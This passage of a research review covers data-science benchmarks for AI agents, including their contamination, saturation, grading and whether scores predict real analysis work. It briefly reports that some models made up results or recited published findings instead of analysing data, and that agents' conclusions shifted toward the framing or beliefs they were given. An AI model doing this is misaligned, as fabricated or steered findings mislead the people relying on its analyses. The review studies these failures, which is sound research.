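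Memorisation could explain such results, since all three benchmarks were public, but models can also answer without the data in other ways. Some QRData questions offer three choices, such as "A causes B", "B causes A" or "no causal relationship", so a model that guesses will be right a third of the time. A model can also use general knowledge, for example to answer whether altitude affects temperature or the other way round. Nie and colleagues list prior knowledge and pattern matching as causes alongside contamination. Isolating memorisation would require altering the data so that the right answers change, much as Lai and colleagues altered the numpy-100 exercises.

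The team called a task shortcut-solvable if at least three of the five models answered it correctly without the files, and removed all such tasks. The filter probably removed some sound questions, because if five models guessed independently on a question with three choices, at least three would be right 21% of the time. It also keeps any question that only one or two of the models had memorised, and it can't detect questions that appear only in later models' training data.

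Filtering lowered every model's accuracy on QRData, by up to about 21% in relative terms, and small open models lost the most. The filter removes questions that most models get right, so scores would have fallen even if the models had not been taking shortcuts. Suppose a model with access to the files answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, including 20 that the filter then removes. Its score drops from 60% to 50% (40 of 80), even if it examined the data carefully every time.

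Before filtering, the team had also read every question and removed the broken ones. One QRData question listed the same answer as both A and B. The reference answer to DAEval's vaccine question lacked a number the question asked for, so no response could be fully checked against it.

### What the cleaned tasks measure

DSGym runs all its tasks in the same isolated notebook environment with the same simple agent program, so scores on different benchmarks are comparable, which they usually aren't. Nie and colleagues included DABStep's questions but did not run the file-withholding test on them.

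| Model | DAEval, cleaned (%) | QRData, cleaned (%) | DABStep, easy (%) | DABStep, hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.3 | 60.2 | 73.6 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 89.5 | 61.8 | 75.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.1 (high effort) | 89.5 | 60.2 | 73.6 | 13.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.7 | 61.4 | 83.3 | 37.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 92.8 | 63.7 | 77.8 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.5 | 45.3 | 58.3 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, further trained | 86.2 | 59.4 | 77.8 | 33.1 |

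GPT-4o, a 2024 model, ranks second on DAEval. The percentages are consistent with a set of 181 questions, in which case GPT-4o is one question behind Kimi K2. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 solves five times as many of DABStep's hard tasks as GPT-4o. Testing only on DAEval would therefore have given the false impression that models stopped improving at data analysis in 2024.

On DABStep, GPT-5.1 solved less than half as many hard tasks as its predecessor, GPT-5, although it did better than GPT-5 on DSGym's prediction tasks. It may have handled DABStep's manual badly or stopped too early, but a general loss of ability is unlikely.

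The last row of the table is more worrying for DABStep. Nie and colleagues had agents explore the QRData and DABStep files, write new questions about them and answer those questions by running code. Training Qwen3-4B, a very small model, on 2,000 of the resulting examples raised its score on DABStep's hard tasks from 2.9% to 33.1%, close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

Some of this improvement was general, since the model also gained 22 points on DAEval, which supplied no training examples. But DataMind-7B, another small model trained for data analysis, scored almost as well on DAEval (85.8%) and only 2.4% on the hard DABStep tasks. The difference is probably due to practice with Adyen's files and fee rules. A company could get a high DABStep score through such practice without making its model better at data analysis in general.

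### Valid submissions and few medals

DSGym's prediction tasks come from Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions. The agent trains a model on past data and submits predictions for new cases, and Kaggle's ranking shows where the agent would have placed among the human competitors. One task in the harder set is forecasting visits to 145,000 Wikipedia pages.

Most of the leading models produced a valid submission in more than 60% of the hard competitions, but almost none won a medal. The best, GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort, made valid submissions in 85.7% of the competitions, beat the median competitor in 14.3% and won medals in 4.8%. These percentages fit a sample of 42 competitions, so 4.8% would be two medals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won none.

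Nie and colleagues blame a "simplicity bias", meaning that agents tended to stop at the first solution that worked. In an image competition, for example, an agent might submit the median value for every case without training a model on the images. Agents that hit an error or a time limit often switched to something simpler, which made the problem worse. One recurring error was the use of an outdated LightGBM argument, a mistake GPT-4 also made in CIBench.

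The agents failed differently on DSBio, a set of 90 questions that biologists and the team drew from published studies. Kimi K2 did best with 43.3%, and GPT-4o scored 33.3%. The team examined 50 failures for each of four models and attributed 85 to 96% of them to poor knowledge of the field. In one case, a model had to compare gene activity in blood and lung cells. It found no label for blood and used lymph nodes as a substitute. Its code ran without errors but gave 0.1761 instead of the correct value, 0.0668.

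### Finding one file among a thousand

DABStep's agents have seven files to read, but in a large organisation, finding the right data can be a large part of the work. *CODA-BENCH* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill with 1,009 tasks. The agent gets a question, such as which five genres are most common among TV shows, and access to a file system with an average of 980 files, of which it needs an average of 1.3.

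The team needed distractor files that resemble the right data, because random files would be easy to rule out. They linked two Kaggle datasets whenever analysts had used both in the same notebook, and made the link stronger for each additional notebook. An algorithm then divided this network into groups of closely related datasets, and each task's file system contains a whole group. The answers come from numbers that analysts had calculated in their notebooks, and a language model wrote a question to fit each one.

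The best system, GPT-5.5 running in a program called Mini-SWE-agent, answered 61.1% of the questions correctly. It used exactly the right files in 83.0% of tasks.

Giving agents the locations of the right files raised scores on CODA-HARD, a subset of 119 tasks that need at least two files and a longer program. GPT-5.5 in another agent program, OpenHands, improved from 44.5% to 68.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 73.1%, from a starting point that the paper gives as 45.4% in one place and 42.9% in another. Without help, GPT-5.5 found the right files in 63.2% of the hard tasks. Its 44.5% score is about 70% of that, close to the 68.9% it scored when given the locations, so it did roughly as well with files it found itself as with files it was given. Better search would remove a large part of the difficulty, but GPT-5.5 would still fail nearly a third of the hard tasks.

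Across 30 groups of datasets, the number of files was so weakly related to GPT-5.5's accuracy that the link could be chance. Accuracy depended more clearly on the share of files that were relevant and on the total size of the data. In several groups with more than 8 gigabytes, accuracy fell almost to zero.

The 61.1% does not show how often an agent would succeed in an ordinary company, because the team designed the questions to keep scores down, however hard such tasks are in practice. During construction, other language models attempted each question, and if too many succeeded, the team had a model rewrite it to be harder.

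### When the result is a report

The earlier benchmarks in this section all require answers that a program can check. Much real analysis ends in a report that combines numbers, charts and conclusions. Two good reports on the same data can differ, so *DSAEval* uses language models as judges. Its 641 problems cover 285 datasets and include image and text data as well as tables. GPT-5 and Grok-4 drafted the questions and reference answers from Kaggle notebooks and textbooks, and checks by software and two experts eliminated 73.5% of the drafts.

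The agent works in a notebook, can look at its own plots, and hands in its code and a report. Two judges, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, then score the reasoning, the code and the result. The total is

score = 0.3 × reasoning + 0.3 × code + 0.4 × result

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 8.16, followed by Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro with 7.91 and GPT-5.2 with 7.71. The judges give partial credit, so a score of 8.16 does not mean the model solved 82% of the problems. The agents were weakest on forecasting and on problems with images or text.

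To check the judges, three doctoral students graded all 641 of Gemini 3 Pro's answers. Their scores differed from the judges' average by only 0.36 points per answer, and the correlation was 0.87. The team had dropped a third judge, Doubao-Seed-1.8, because its scores were much further from the students'. The two remaining judges differed by an average of a full point per answer, more than the gap between first and fifth place. Much of that difference disappears when scores are averaged over hundreds of problems, and the two judges ranked the 13 models in nearly the same order.

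The human check covered only Gemini. One of the two judges is a Claude model, and a judge may give higher scores to the style of its own model family. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led MiMo-V2-Pro by only a quarter of a point, so such a preference could affect their order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the most expensive model, at about $1.08 per task, while MiMo-V2-Flash, a cheaper Xiaomi model, cost $0.007.

### Working with a mouse and keyboard

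*DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) made the setting more realistic still by giving the agent a complete Linux desktop with a code editor, notebooks and a web browser. The agent receives screenshots and acts by clicking and typing. Four experts spent about 400 hours writing the 275 tasks. In one, the agent computes a battery-efficiency ratio from a table of mobile phones, draws a bar chart of the average for different groups of phones, and names the group with the highest value.

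A program checks the agent's output files. For instance, a correlation must be within 0.01 of the correct value. For about a tenth of the tasks, a language model also judges the charts. Classification models pass if they reach a minimum score, such as an accuracy of 0.7, so an agent that settles for the first model that works, as many did in DSGym's competitions, can pass these tasks.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 56.7% of the tasks, and three human participants solved 85.1%. GPT-5 was the next-best model at 29.8%, and no open model solved more than 1%.

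The previous version, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 9.2% on DSAgentBench, far behind GPT-4o's 24.5%. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored five times as high as GPT-4o on DABStep's hard tasks and come first in DSAEval. The reversal suggests that most of the difficulty in DSAgentBench lies in operating the desktop. Rahman and colleagues examined failed attempts and found that misreading the screen or clicking in the wrong place caused almost all of the open models' failures and was also GPT-4o's main problem. Errors in code and reasoning became common only among models that could handle the desktop. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rise to 56.7% therefore probably reflects better computer use more than better data analysis.

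### The model or the tools around it

An agent's score depends on both the language model and the program that runs it, which sets the model's input, available actions and step limit. Several of the studies changed one of the two while holding the other fixed.

| Change | Held fixed | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands to Mini-SWE-agent | GPT-5.5 on CODA-BENCH | 1.4 |
| OpenHands to Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 on CODA-BENCH | 2.6 |
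| Kimi K2.6 to GPT-5.5 | OpenHands on CODA-BENCH | 15.9 |
| Limit of 15 steps to 50 | GPT-4o on DSAgentBench | 1.3 |
| Advice to prefer the command line | GPT-4o on DSAgentBench | 1.4 |
| Text description of the screen added | Claude Sonnet 4.6 on DSAgentBench | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | Same desktop with text description | 47.5 |

Changing the model made far more difference than changing the program. GPT-5.5's scores with the two programs differ by 1.4 points, which could be due to chance. The same was true on DABStep, where GPT-4o solved 23 of the hard tasks with Egg and colleagues' simple program and 28 with DSGym's, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 140 with DSGym's. Most of the rise from about 15% to 37% must come from better models.

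The program had a larger effect on cost. In CODA-BENCH, GPT-5.5 took 32.5 turns per task in Mini-SWE-agent and 6.8 in OpenAI's Codex, with nearly equal accuracy. But the Codex sessions used almost four times as much text and cost about $1.39 per task, compared with $0.39 in Mini-SWE-agent.

Two of the small gains in the table may be misleading, because Rahman and colleagues tested the step limit and the command-line advice on GPT-4o. A model that mostly fails by clicking in the wrong place gains little from a higher step limit. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, a system built for operating computers, used all 15 steps even in its successful attempts, so the limit probably held it back.

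A prompt that doesn't suit a model can also sharply lower its score. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, scored close to zero on DABStep until Egg and colleagues wrote a different prompt for them. A more elaborate system built around a model may raise its score too. Wizwand's *data analysis* page lists an agent called DS-STAR at 45.2% on the hard DABStep tasks, above any plain model in DSGym, but that score reflects both the model and the system.

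Longer reasoning helped much more on some tasks than on others. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from none to high added 1.3 points on DABStep's hard tasks. On MLE-bench Lite, a set of 22 older Kaggle competitions, the same change raised the number in which GPT-5.1 beat the median competitor from five to ten. DABStep's fee questions each have one right answer, and more reasoning doesn't help if the agent has overlooked a rule. In a Kaggle competition there is nearly always a better model to find, so an agent that keeps working can keep improving its score.

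### How quickly the agent benchmarks are being used up

Akhtar and colleagues' index varies widely across these benchmarks. It approaches 1 when chance could explain the differences between the top five models. The table counts each model once, with its best agent program, and leaves out the specially trained Qwen3-4B and DS-STAR.

| Benchmark | Questions | Best model (%) | Fifth model (%) | Index |
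|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAEval, cleaned | about 180 | 92.8 | 90.6 | 0.96 |
| QRData, cleaned | about 250 | 63.7 | 60.2 | 0.96 |
| DABStep, hard | 378 | 37.0 | 22.0 | 0.34 |
| CODA-BENCH | 1,009 | 61.1 | 47.8 | 0.32 |
| DSAgentBench | 275 | 56.7 | 19.0 | 0.003 |

DAEval is saturated. It appeared in 2024, and no later model has outscored the best one from that year, so for less than a year it was useful for comparing the best models. QRData has the same index, but its scores are near 60%, so it is stagnant rather than saturated. GPT-4o and models more than a year newer score about the same on it, perhaps because the data cannot settle some of its cause-and-effect questions.

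The other three could still separate models when the researchers tested them, but scores were rising fast. The best plain-model result on DABStep's hard tasks rose from 14.6% to 37.0% between two models released about five months apart in 2025. If that pace had held, scores would be approaching 100% around the end of 2026. Adyen seems to think the first version has served its purpose, since it has closed the *DABStep Leaderboard*'s list of validated results to new entries and announced a second version.

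On DSAgentBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed 63% of the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and human performance. Another gain 60% as large would close the rest. The newest models in the table are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. None of these studies includes Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so the best scores achievable in December 2026 are probably higher than those in the table.

An agent benchmark with fixed answers probably stays useful for one to two years, or less if its questions spell out the method, as DAEval's do. Kaggle competitions should last longer because their scoring scale extends to the best human competitors, and in January 2026 the strongest agents still scored below the median competitor in at least 85% of the hard competitions.

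## Whether benchmark scores predict real analysis work

Anyone who chooses a model by its score on DS-1000 or BigCodeBench assumes that the score predicts how well the model will do the analyses they need. Researchers disagree about whether it does, and almost nobody has tested this directly.

### Why scores might carry over

In 2022, when the best model solved 43.3% of DS-1000, Lai and colleagues already concluded that such models could make data analysis more accessible. Nearly every analysis includes steps like those in the benchmark, such as joining tables, removing duplicates and fitting a model, and a mistake in any of them can make the conclusion wrong. A language model that makes fewer such mistakes should produce better analyses, even if the benchmark covers only part of the job.

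Scores on different benchmarks also tend to correlate. CIBench scores, for example, correlate with scores on six older tests, including one of school mathematics. If tests built by different teams from different material rank models in similar ways, they probably measure some shared ability, which should also help with work that no test covers.

The argument is strongest when scores approach the ceiling. If the best models all solved 97% of a benchmark with clear questions and sound tests, so that it was saturated in Akhtar and colleagues' sense, it would be reasonable to conclude that these models had mastered well-specified library coding. The benchmark couldn't show which of them was better, but it could still screen out models that lack this skill. However, no model has a published score near 97% on DS-1000, ODEX, BigCodeBench or CIBench, so the argument is still hypothetical for these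 four.

### What the tasks leave out

Sceptics point to the decisions made before a benchmark task begins. In the DS-1000 problem about inverse columns, the model only had to write the code, because somebody had already decided that the analysis needed inverses, that this was the right table and that its values were reliable.

Michels and colleagues argue that models do best on tasks that can be checked mechanically, such as with a set of tests, and that benchmarks consist entirely of such tasks, so scores rise quickly and overstate what models can do elsewhere. Their evidence comes from software development, but the argument may apply even more to data analysis, which seldom comes with tests. Without tests, an analyst may not notice that a script counts some customers twice, because it still runs without an error and prints a believable total.

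For each of 34 evaluations, Testini and colleagues recorded which of 16 data-science activities it involves. The table gives the counts for eight of these activities.

| Activity | Evaluations that involve it (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Exploring the data and spotting problems | 30 |
| Cleaning and preparing the data | 24 |
| Building models | 23 |
| Defining the business problem | 4 |
| Discovering useful new data sources | 4 |
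| Relating results back to business goals | 4 |
| Acquiring data | 0 |
| Devising products from the results | 0 |

Even these counts overstate what the benchmarks score, because they include activities that a task requires but the grader doesn't score. Four evaluations involve defining the business problem, for example, but none of them directly scores it. DS-1000 involves three of the 16 activities and directly scores only data preparation. Testini and colleagues did not classify ODEX, BigCodeBench or CIBench, but the results for ODEX and BigCodeBench would probably be similar to those for DS-1000.

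The gaps have practical causes. Exploratory work has no single right answer to grade against, and defining a business problem requires talking to a client, but few evaluations include even a simulated client.

Some of the gaps may matter less than the table suggests, because the list describes how people work. Testini and colleagues point out that cities automated lamplighting by switching to electric lights, not by building robots that climb ladders. A model that can take in a large table directly may not need to draw charts to explore it, so a low score for charts would not necessarily mean that it explores data poorly. But a model still has to know what the client wants, whatever method it uses.

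### Equal on puzzles, unequal on data science

Models that tie on one benchmark should come close to tying on another if the benchmarks measure one shared ability. *StarCoder* (2023) reported an early counterexample. The table shows the StarCoder model, its base version, and three other models available at the time. Cushman is a small Codex model, and SantaCoder has about a billion parameters.

| Model | HumanEval (%) | DS-1000, completion (%) | ODEX, English (%) |
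|---|---|---|---|
| Cushman | 30.7 | 18.1 | 31.9 |
| StarCoderBase | 30.4 | 23.8 | 46.5 |
| StarCoder | 33.6 | 26.0 | 44.7 |
| CodeGen-Mono | close to StarCoderBase | 11.7 | 33.7 |
| SantaCoder | not in the comparison | 5.7 | 37.7 |

Cushman and StarCoderBase scored almost the same on HumanEval's Python puzzles, but StarCoderBase solved almost a third more DS-1000 problems. CodeGen-Mono, a version of CodeGen with extra Python training, did much worse than either on DS-1000, although the paper describes it as competitive with StarCoderBase on HumanEval. The paper contradicts itself about CodeGen-Mono's exact HumanEval standing. It calls StarCoder the best open model on that test, but also reports that CodeGen-Mono, another open model, slightly outperformed StarCoder.

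In the last two columns, SantaCoder came last on DS-1000 but beat Cushman and CodeGen-Mono on ODEX. This is more surprising, because both benchmarks test library code from Stack Overflow. One possible reason is that DS-1000 prompts are about ten times as long. A small model may be able to produce the right function but fail to follow a long description.

These models were weak by today's standards and fairly close in ability, so modest differences could easily change their order. But the same thing happens with newer models. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly tied on DAEval but were far apart on DABStep's hard questions. If scores on two data-science benchmarks can diverge this much, a score on either is weak evidence of how well a model would handle a whole project.

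### Forty student projects and seven models

*Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (Hughes and Alexander, 2026) tested models on whole projects, using an assignment adapted from an upper-year undergraduate course at the University of Toronto. Each student picks a dataset from the city's open-data site, writes a short paper about it, and hands in the code that downloads, cleans and tests the data so that someone else can reproduce the work.

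Forty students agreed to let Hughes and Alexander use their projects. Two human experts marked each project in 17 categories worth 45 points in total, and discussed disagreements until they settled on a mark. The researchers used these marks to calibrate an automatic grader built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Seven models then produced five projects each, and the grader marked every project three times. When a step failed, for example because a script crashed, the system sent the model the error message and asked it to try again.

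| Model | Average score (%) | Retries over five projects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78 | 7 |
| Grok-4 | 70 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59 | 22 |
| Llama 4 | 51 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 6 |

Among the first six models, those that needed fewer retries scored at least as well as the others, as one would expect if coding skill carries over to whole projects. GPT-4o does not follow this pattern. It tops Eval Arena's DS-1000 list and needed only six retries, but its five projects were by far the worst, scoring between 13% and 48%, while Claude Opus 4.6's all scored between 84% and 87%. Evidently a model can write code that runs and still produce a poor project, though GPT-4o lost marks for broken formatting in some papers as well as for poor judgement.

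The models differed most on work that needs judgement. Many got full or nearly full marks for their titles, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.93 out of 3 for its data tests. But no model got full marks for the abstract, where Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.80 out of 4. Many were bad at explaining measurement, which is how something in the world becomes an entry in the dataset. Weaker projects often didn't explain why the model chose its variables or cleaned the data as it did. Hughes and Alexander found that the introductions and discussions used the right words but communicated little.

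All this supports the sceptics, but none of the rubric's 17 categories is specifically about whether the numbers are right. The grader marked the data and discussion sections from the paper's source file without reading the script that cleaned the data, so it would have had little chance of noticing if a model had dropped half the rows by mistake. DS-1000 has the opposite weakness of checking little except the result. The rubric also gives points for things that matter less outside a university, such as citing Python and avoiding a list of banned words.

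The models had more help than the students. They chose from three datasets instead of the whole site, because many models had struggled to find a suitable one. They also worked through nine separate steps and saw the relevant part of the rubric at each step. This help removed some of the judgement that the assignment was meant to test.

Hughes and Alexander conclude that the best three models perform about as well as a good undergraduate, since an A− requires 80%, or 36 points. That conclusion depends on the grader. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both marked the 40 student projects, their rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.85, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an average of 25.4 points and GPT-5.2 gave 20.3. Taking five points off Claude Opus 4.6's average of 38 would put it below an A−.

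A fairer comparison uses the same grader for students and models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the students an average grade of 56%, and five of the seven models scored higher. So the best models outperformed a typical student in this course, at least on what the rubric measures. The ranking among the top models is less certain, because each produced only five projects and a Claude model graded them.

### One dataset, many conclusions

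A benchmark needs questions with a right answer, or at least a small set of acceptable answers, but many real questions can be answered in several defensible ways. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave the same ten years of trading data for an S&P 500 index fund to 150 agents, 100 running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent independently tested six hypotheses about the market.

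One hypothesis was about how trading volume had changed. Some agents measured volume in dollars and others in shares, which can show different trends because the dollar figure also rises with the price. The middle half of all the agents' estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, but among agents that used the same unit, it spanned at most 0.25 points.

This result supports both sides. Agents that chose the same unit got nearly the same answer from about seven billion rows of data, which suggests that they coded the analysis reliably. But the choice of unit accounted for 95% of the variation, and a DS-1000 problem could not test that choice because the prompt would have to specify the unit. Not every hypothesis depended so heavily on one choice. For one measure of trading costs, the most influential choice explained only 14% of the variation.

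Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet also consistently preferred different methods, so a company that switches models could get different findings even if both models write flawless code. Reviews by other AI agents barely reduced the disagreement. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it a great deal, but mainly because the agents imitated them.

Such disagreement is not necessarily a failure. Gao and Xiao modelled their study on an earlier one in which 164 teams of human researchers also disagreed, over an even wider range of methods. Grading against a single reference answer would count many of those experts as wrong.

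In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) found more outright failures. They ran four models 4,946 times on three datasets and specified exactly which quantity to estimate. An automatic auditor, again Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full record of each run and rejected about a third of the runs. In pilot runs, some models invented their results, and others recalled published findings instead of analysing the data.

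| Model | Rejected, neutral prompt (%) | Rejected, all prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 18 |
| Qwen3 235B | 19 | 26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29 | 28 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29 | 48 |

The auditor rejected the specialised coding model more often than the smaller, general-purpose Qwen model. This suggests that better coding skill doesn't guarantee better analysis, though the two models differ in other ways too. Much of the gap comes from prompts that asked the model to look for evidence supporting the hypothesis, where the auditor rejected more than 80% of the coding model's runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rejection rate may make it look better than it is, because it was judging its own work.

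The way a user frames the question can also change the answer. Some prompts openly encouraged the model to look for a result that supported the hypothesis, while others described the hypothesis as implausible. Among the runs that passed the audit, the share that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the encouraging prompts, depending on the dataset. An analyst should resist such pressure, but DS-1000 and BigCodeBench don't test whether a model does.

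In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs about questions such as whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state. They told the agents to analyse the data rigorously and did not ask for a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and chose one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs tended to reach opposing conclusions, even after the researchers had scrambled the immigration data to remove any real relationship.

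Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field then judged 40 of the analyses. They did not know that an agent had done the work, or which belief it had. In 31 cases (78%), at least two of the three reviewers found no major error. The reviewers had only a summary of the method, so they could not have found mistakes in the code. They also often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Grades for real analysis are therefore much noisier than DS-1000 test results, which makes it harder to show that benchmark scores predict those grades.

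### Analysts working with a model

In most companies, an analyst uses the model and remains responsible for the result. In the largest relevant experiment, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers were randomly assigned to work without AI or with one of 13 language models. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included analysing the results of an A/B test, which compares two versions of something such as a web page. Experienced people from the same profession graded the work from 0 to 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled the participant's pay.

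On tasks that needed no outside tools, people without AI averaged 3.52 and people with AI 4.34. Merali also had 11 models do these tasks alone. The models' average grade rose by about half a point with every tenfold increase in training compute, and the best averaged more than 6. But people averaged about 4.35 whether they used stronger or weaker models, so people who had the best models handed in worse work than those models produced alone.

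Merali's explanation is that people can improve a draft that is slightly better than their own work, but make a much better one worse, bringing it closer to their own level. Some participants may also have used the model for only part of the task, since they rated their use of it at 3.59 out of 5 on average. The result is unlikely to be due to chance, because even the upper end of the margin of error, a gain of roughly 0.3 points per tenfold increase in computing power, is well below the half point that the models gained alone.

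Merali also reports that each year of model progress cut the time people needed by 8%. This figure is less convincing because the calculation treats people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, which mixes the benefit of a newer model with the benefit of having any model. Among people with AI, the link between computing power and speed could easily be due to chance, and the same is true for the data analysts alone.

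The experiment compares models by computing power and release date, not benchmark scores. Models with more computing power usually score higher on benchmarks too, so Merali's results suggest that benchmark gains carry over to the work a model produces alone, but that much of the benefit disappears when a person uses the model. However, the participants had only a text chatbot without data-analysis tools, and may work differently with a current agent.

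*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite mismatch, in which a model that almost always failed alone was a real help to people. Its 45 participants were students and recent graduates who regularly used coding assistants. Each did four programming tasks, two with GitHub Copilot and two without.

| Who did the task | Tasks solved (%) | Average share of tests passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
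| Copilot alone, with Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7 | 19.2 |
| People alone | 18.9 | 33.5 |
| People with Copilot | 31.1 | 50.3 |

The result in the first row is low because Luo and colleagues deliberately included vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented code, and kept only the kinds of task that leading models nearly always failed. Comparing people with and without Copilot is more useful. They solved 28 of 90 tasks with it and 17 of 90 without it, a difference that chance would rarely produce. About half said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI suggested, so they were using it for more than faster typing.

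Only a third of the task templates are for data scientists, and the rest are for software developers and machine-learning engineers, so the overall improvement may not hold for data science. The models also date from July 2025, and Luo and colleagues expect newer ones to solve some of these tasks without help.

The two experiments suggest that a model's score when working alone is a poor guide to how much it will help an analyst. Merali's participants benefited no more from much better models than from weaker ones, and Luo and colleagues' participants benefited from a model that scored close to zero.

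### Evidence from software development

Most field evidence on professionals using AI comes from software development, and it is mixed. Michels and colleagues describe an experiment in three organisations in which developers completed 26% more tasks a week with AI. They also describe a trial by the research organisation METR in which 16 experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI on their own established projects. Monitoring data from development teams showed some individual gains, but also a steep rise in time spent reviewing code.

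Michels and colleagues suggest that AI speeds up work on new code but helps less with old and complicated code, or even slows people down. No study has yet tested this.

These figures may not apply to data analysis. If the suggestion is right, AI helps most with short, new scripts, which analysts often write. But programmers have tests that catch many of the model's mistakes, while analysts may have to find them by judging whether the result makes sense. That extra checking could use up the time saved. There seems to be no comparable field study of data analysts doing their own jobs. Testini and colleagues called for one in 2025 to check benchmark results against real use.

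### What a proper test would need

To find out whether scores transfer, researchers would have to score the same models on a benchmark and on real projects, then calculate the correlation. The existing studies can't be combined to do this because only one of Hughes and Alexander's seven models, GPT-4o, also appears on Eval Arena's DS-1000 list.

The number of models matters a great deal. If a study finds a correlation of r across n models, the usual 95% range for the true correlation is

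tanh( artanh(r) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3) )

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent and artanh its inverse. The DS-1000 and ODEX scores of the five models in the *StarCoder* comparison have a correlation of 0.63, but the formula gives a range from −0.57 to 0.97. Five models therefore can't even show whether the relationship is positive or negative. The next table gives the ranges for a correlation of 0.8, which most people would consider strong.

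| Number of models | 95% range if the observed correlation is 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.12 to 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.88 |

A useful study would need at least about twenty models. The formula also assumes the models are independent, which is optimistic when several come from the same company and share training data.

The study should also report the correlation among the strongest models alone, because a sample that mixes weak and strong models would produce a high correlation almost automatically, as with CIBench. On a saturated benchmark, the correlation among the strongest models will be close to zero, because the remaining differences between their scores are mostly due to chance.

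Noisy grades would make the relationship look weaker than it is. If half the variation in project grades came from the graders rather than the work, a true correlation of 0.9 would be measured as about 0.64, even with a perfectly precise benchmark. Several people should therefore grade every project, without knowing which model or person did it. The graders should also rerun the code and check the numbers, which neither Hughes and Alexander's grader nor Miao and colleagues' reviewers did. The projects should start from a client's question and raw files, with no hint about the method, and in some, an analyst should work with the model.

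The researchers should also check the benchmark runs for the formatting failures that Ouyang and colleagues found on DS-1000. Otherwise they would be correlating project quality with formatting.

The easiest first step would be to use existing grades. Merali has 109 graded answers from 11 models working alone, and anyone with access to those models could run them on DS-1000 and compare the results. Merali's tasks are short, and only some involve data analysis. With 11 models, even a correlation of 0.8 would have a wide 95% confidence interval, from 0.38 to 0.95, but it would exclude zero.
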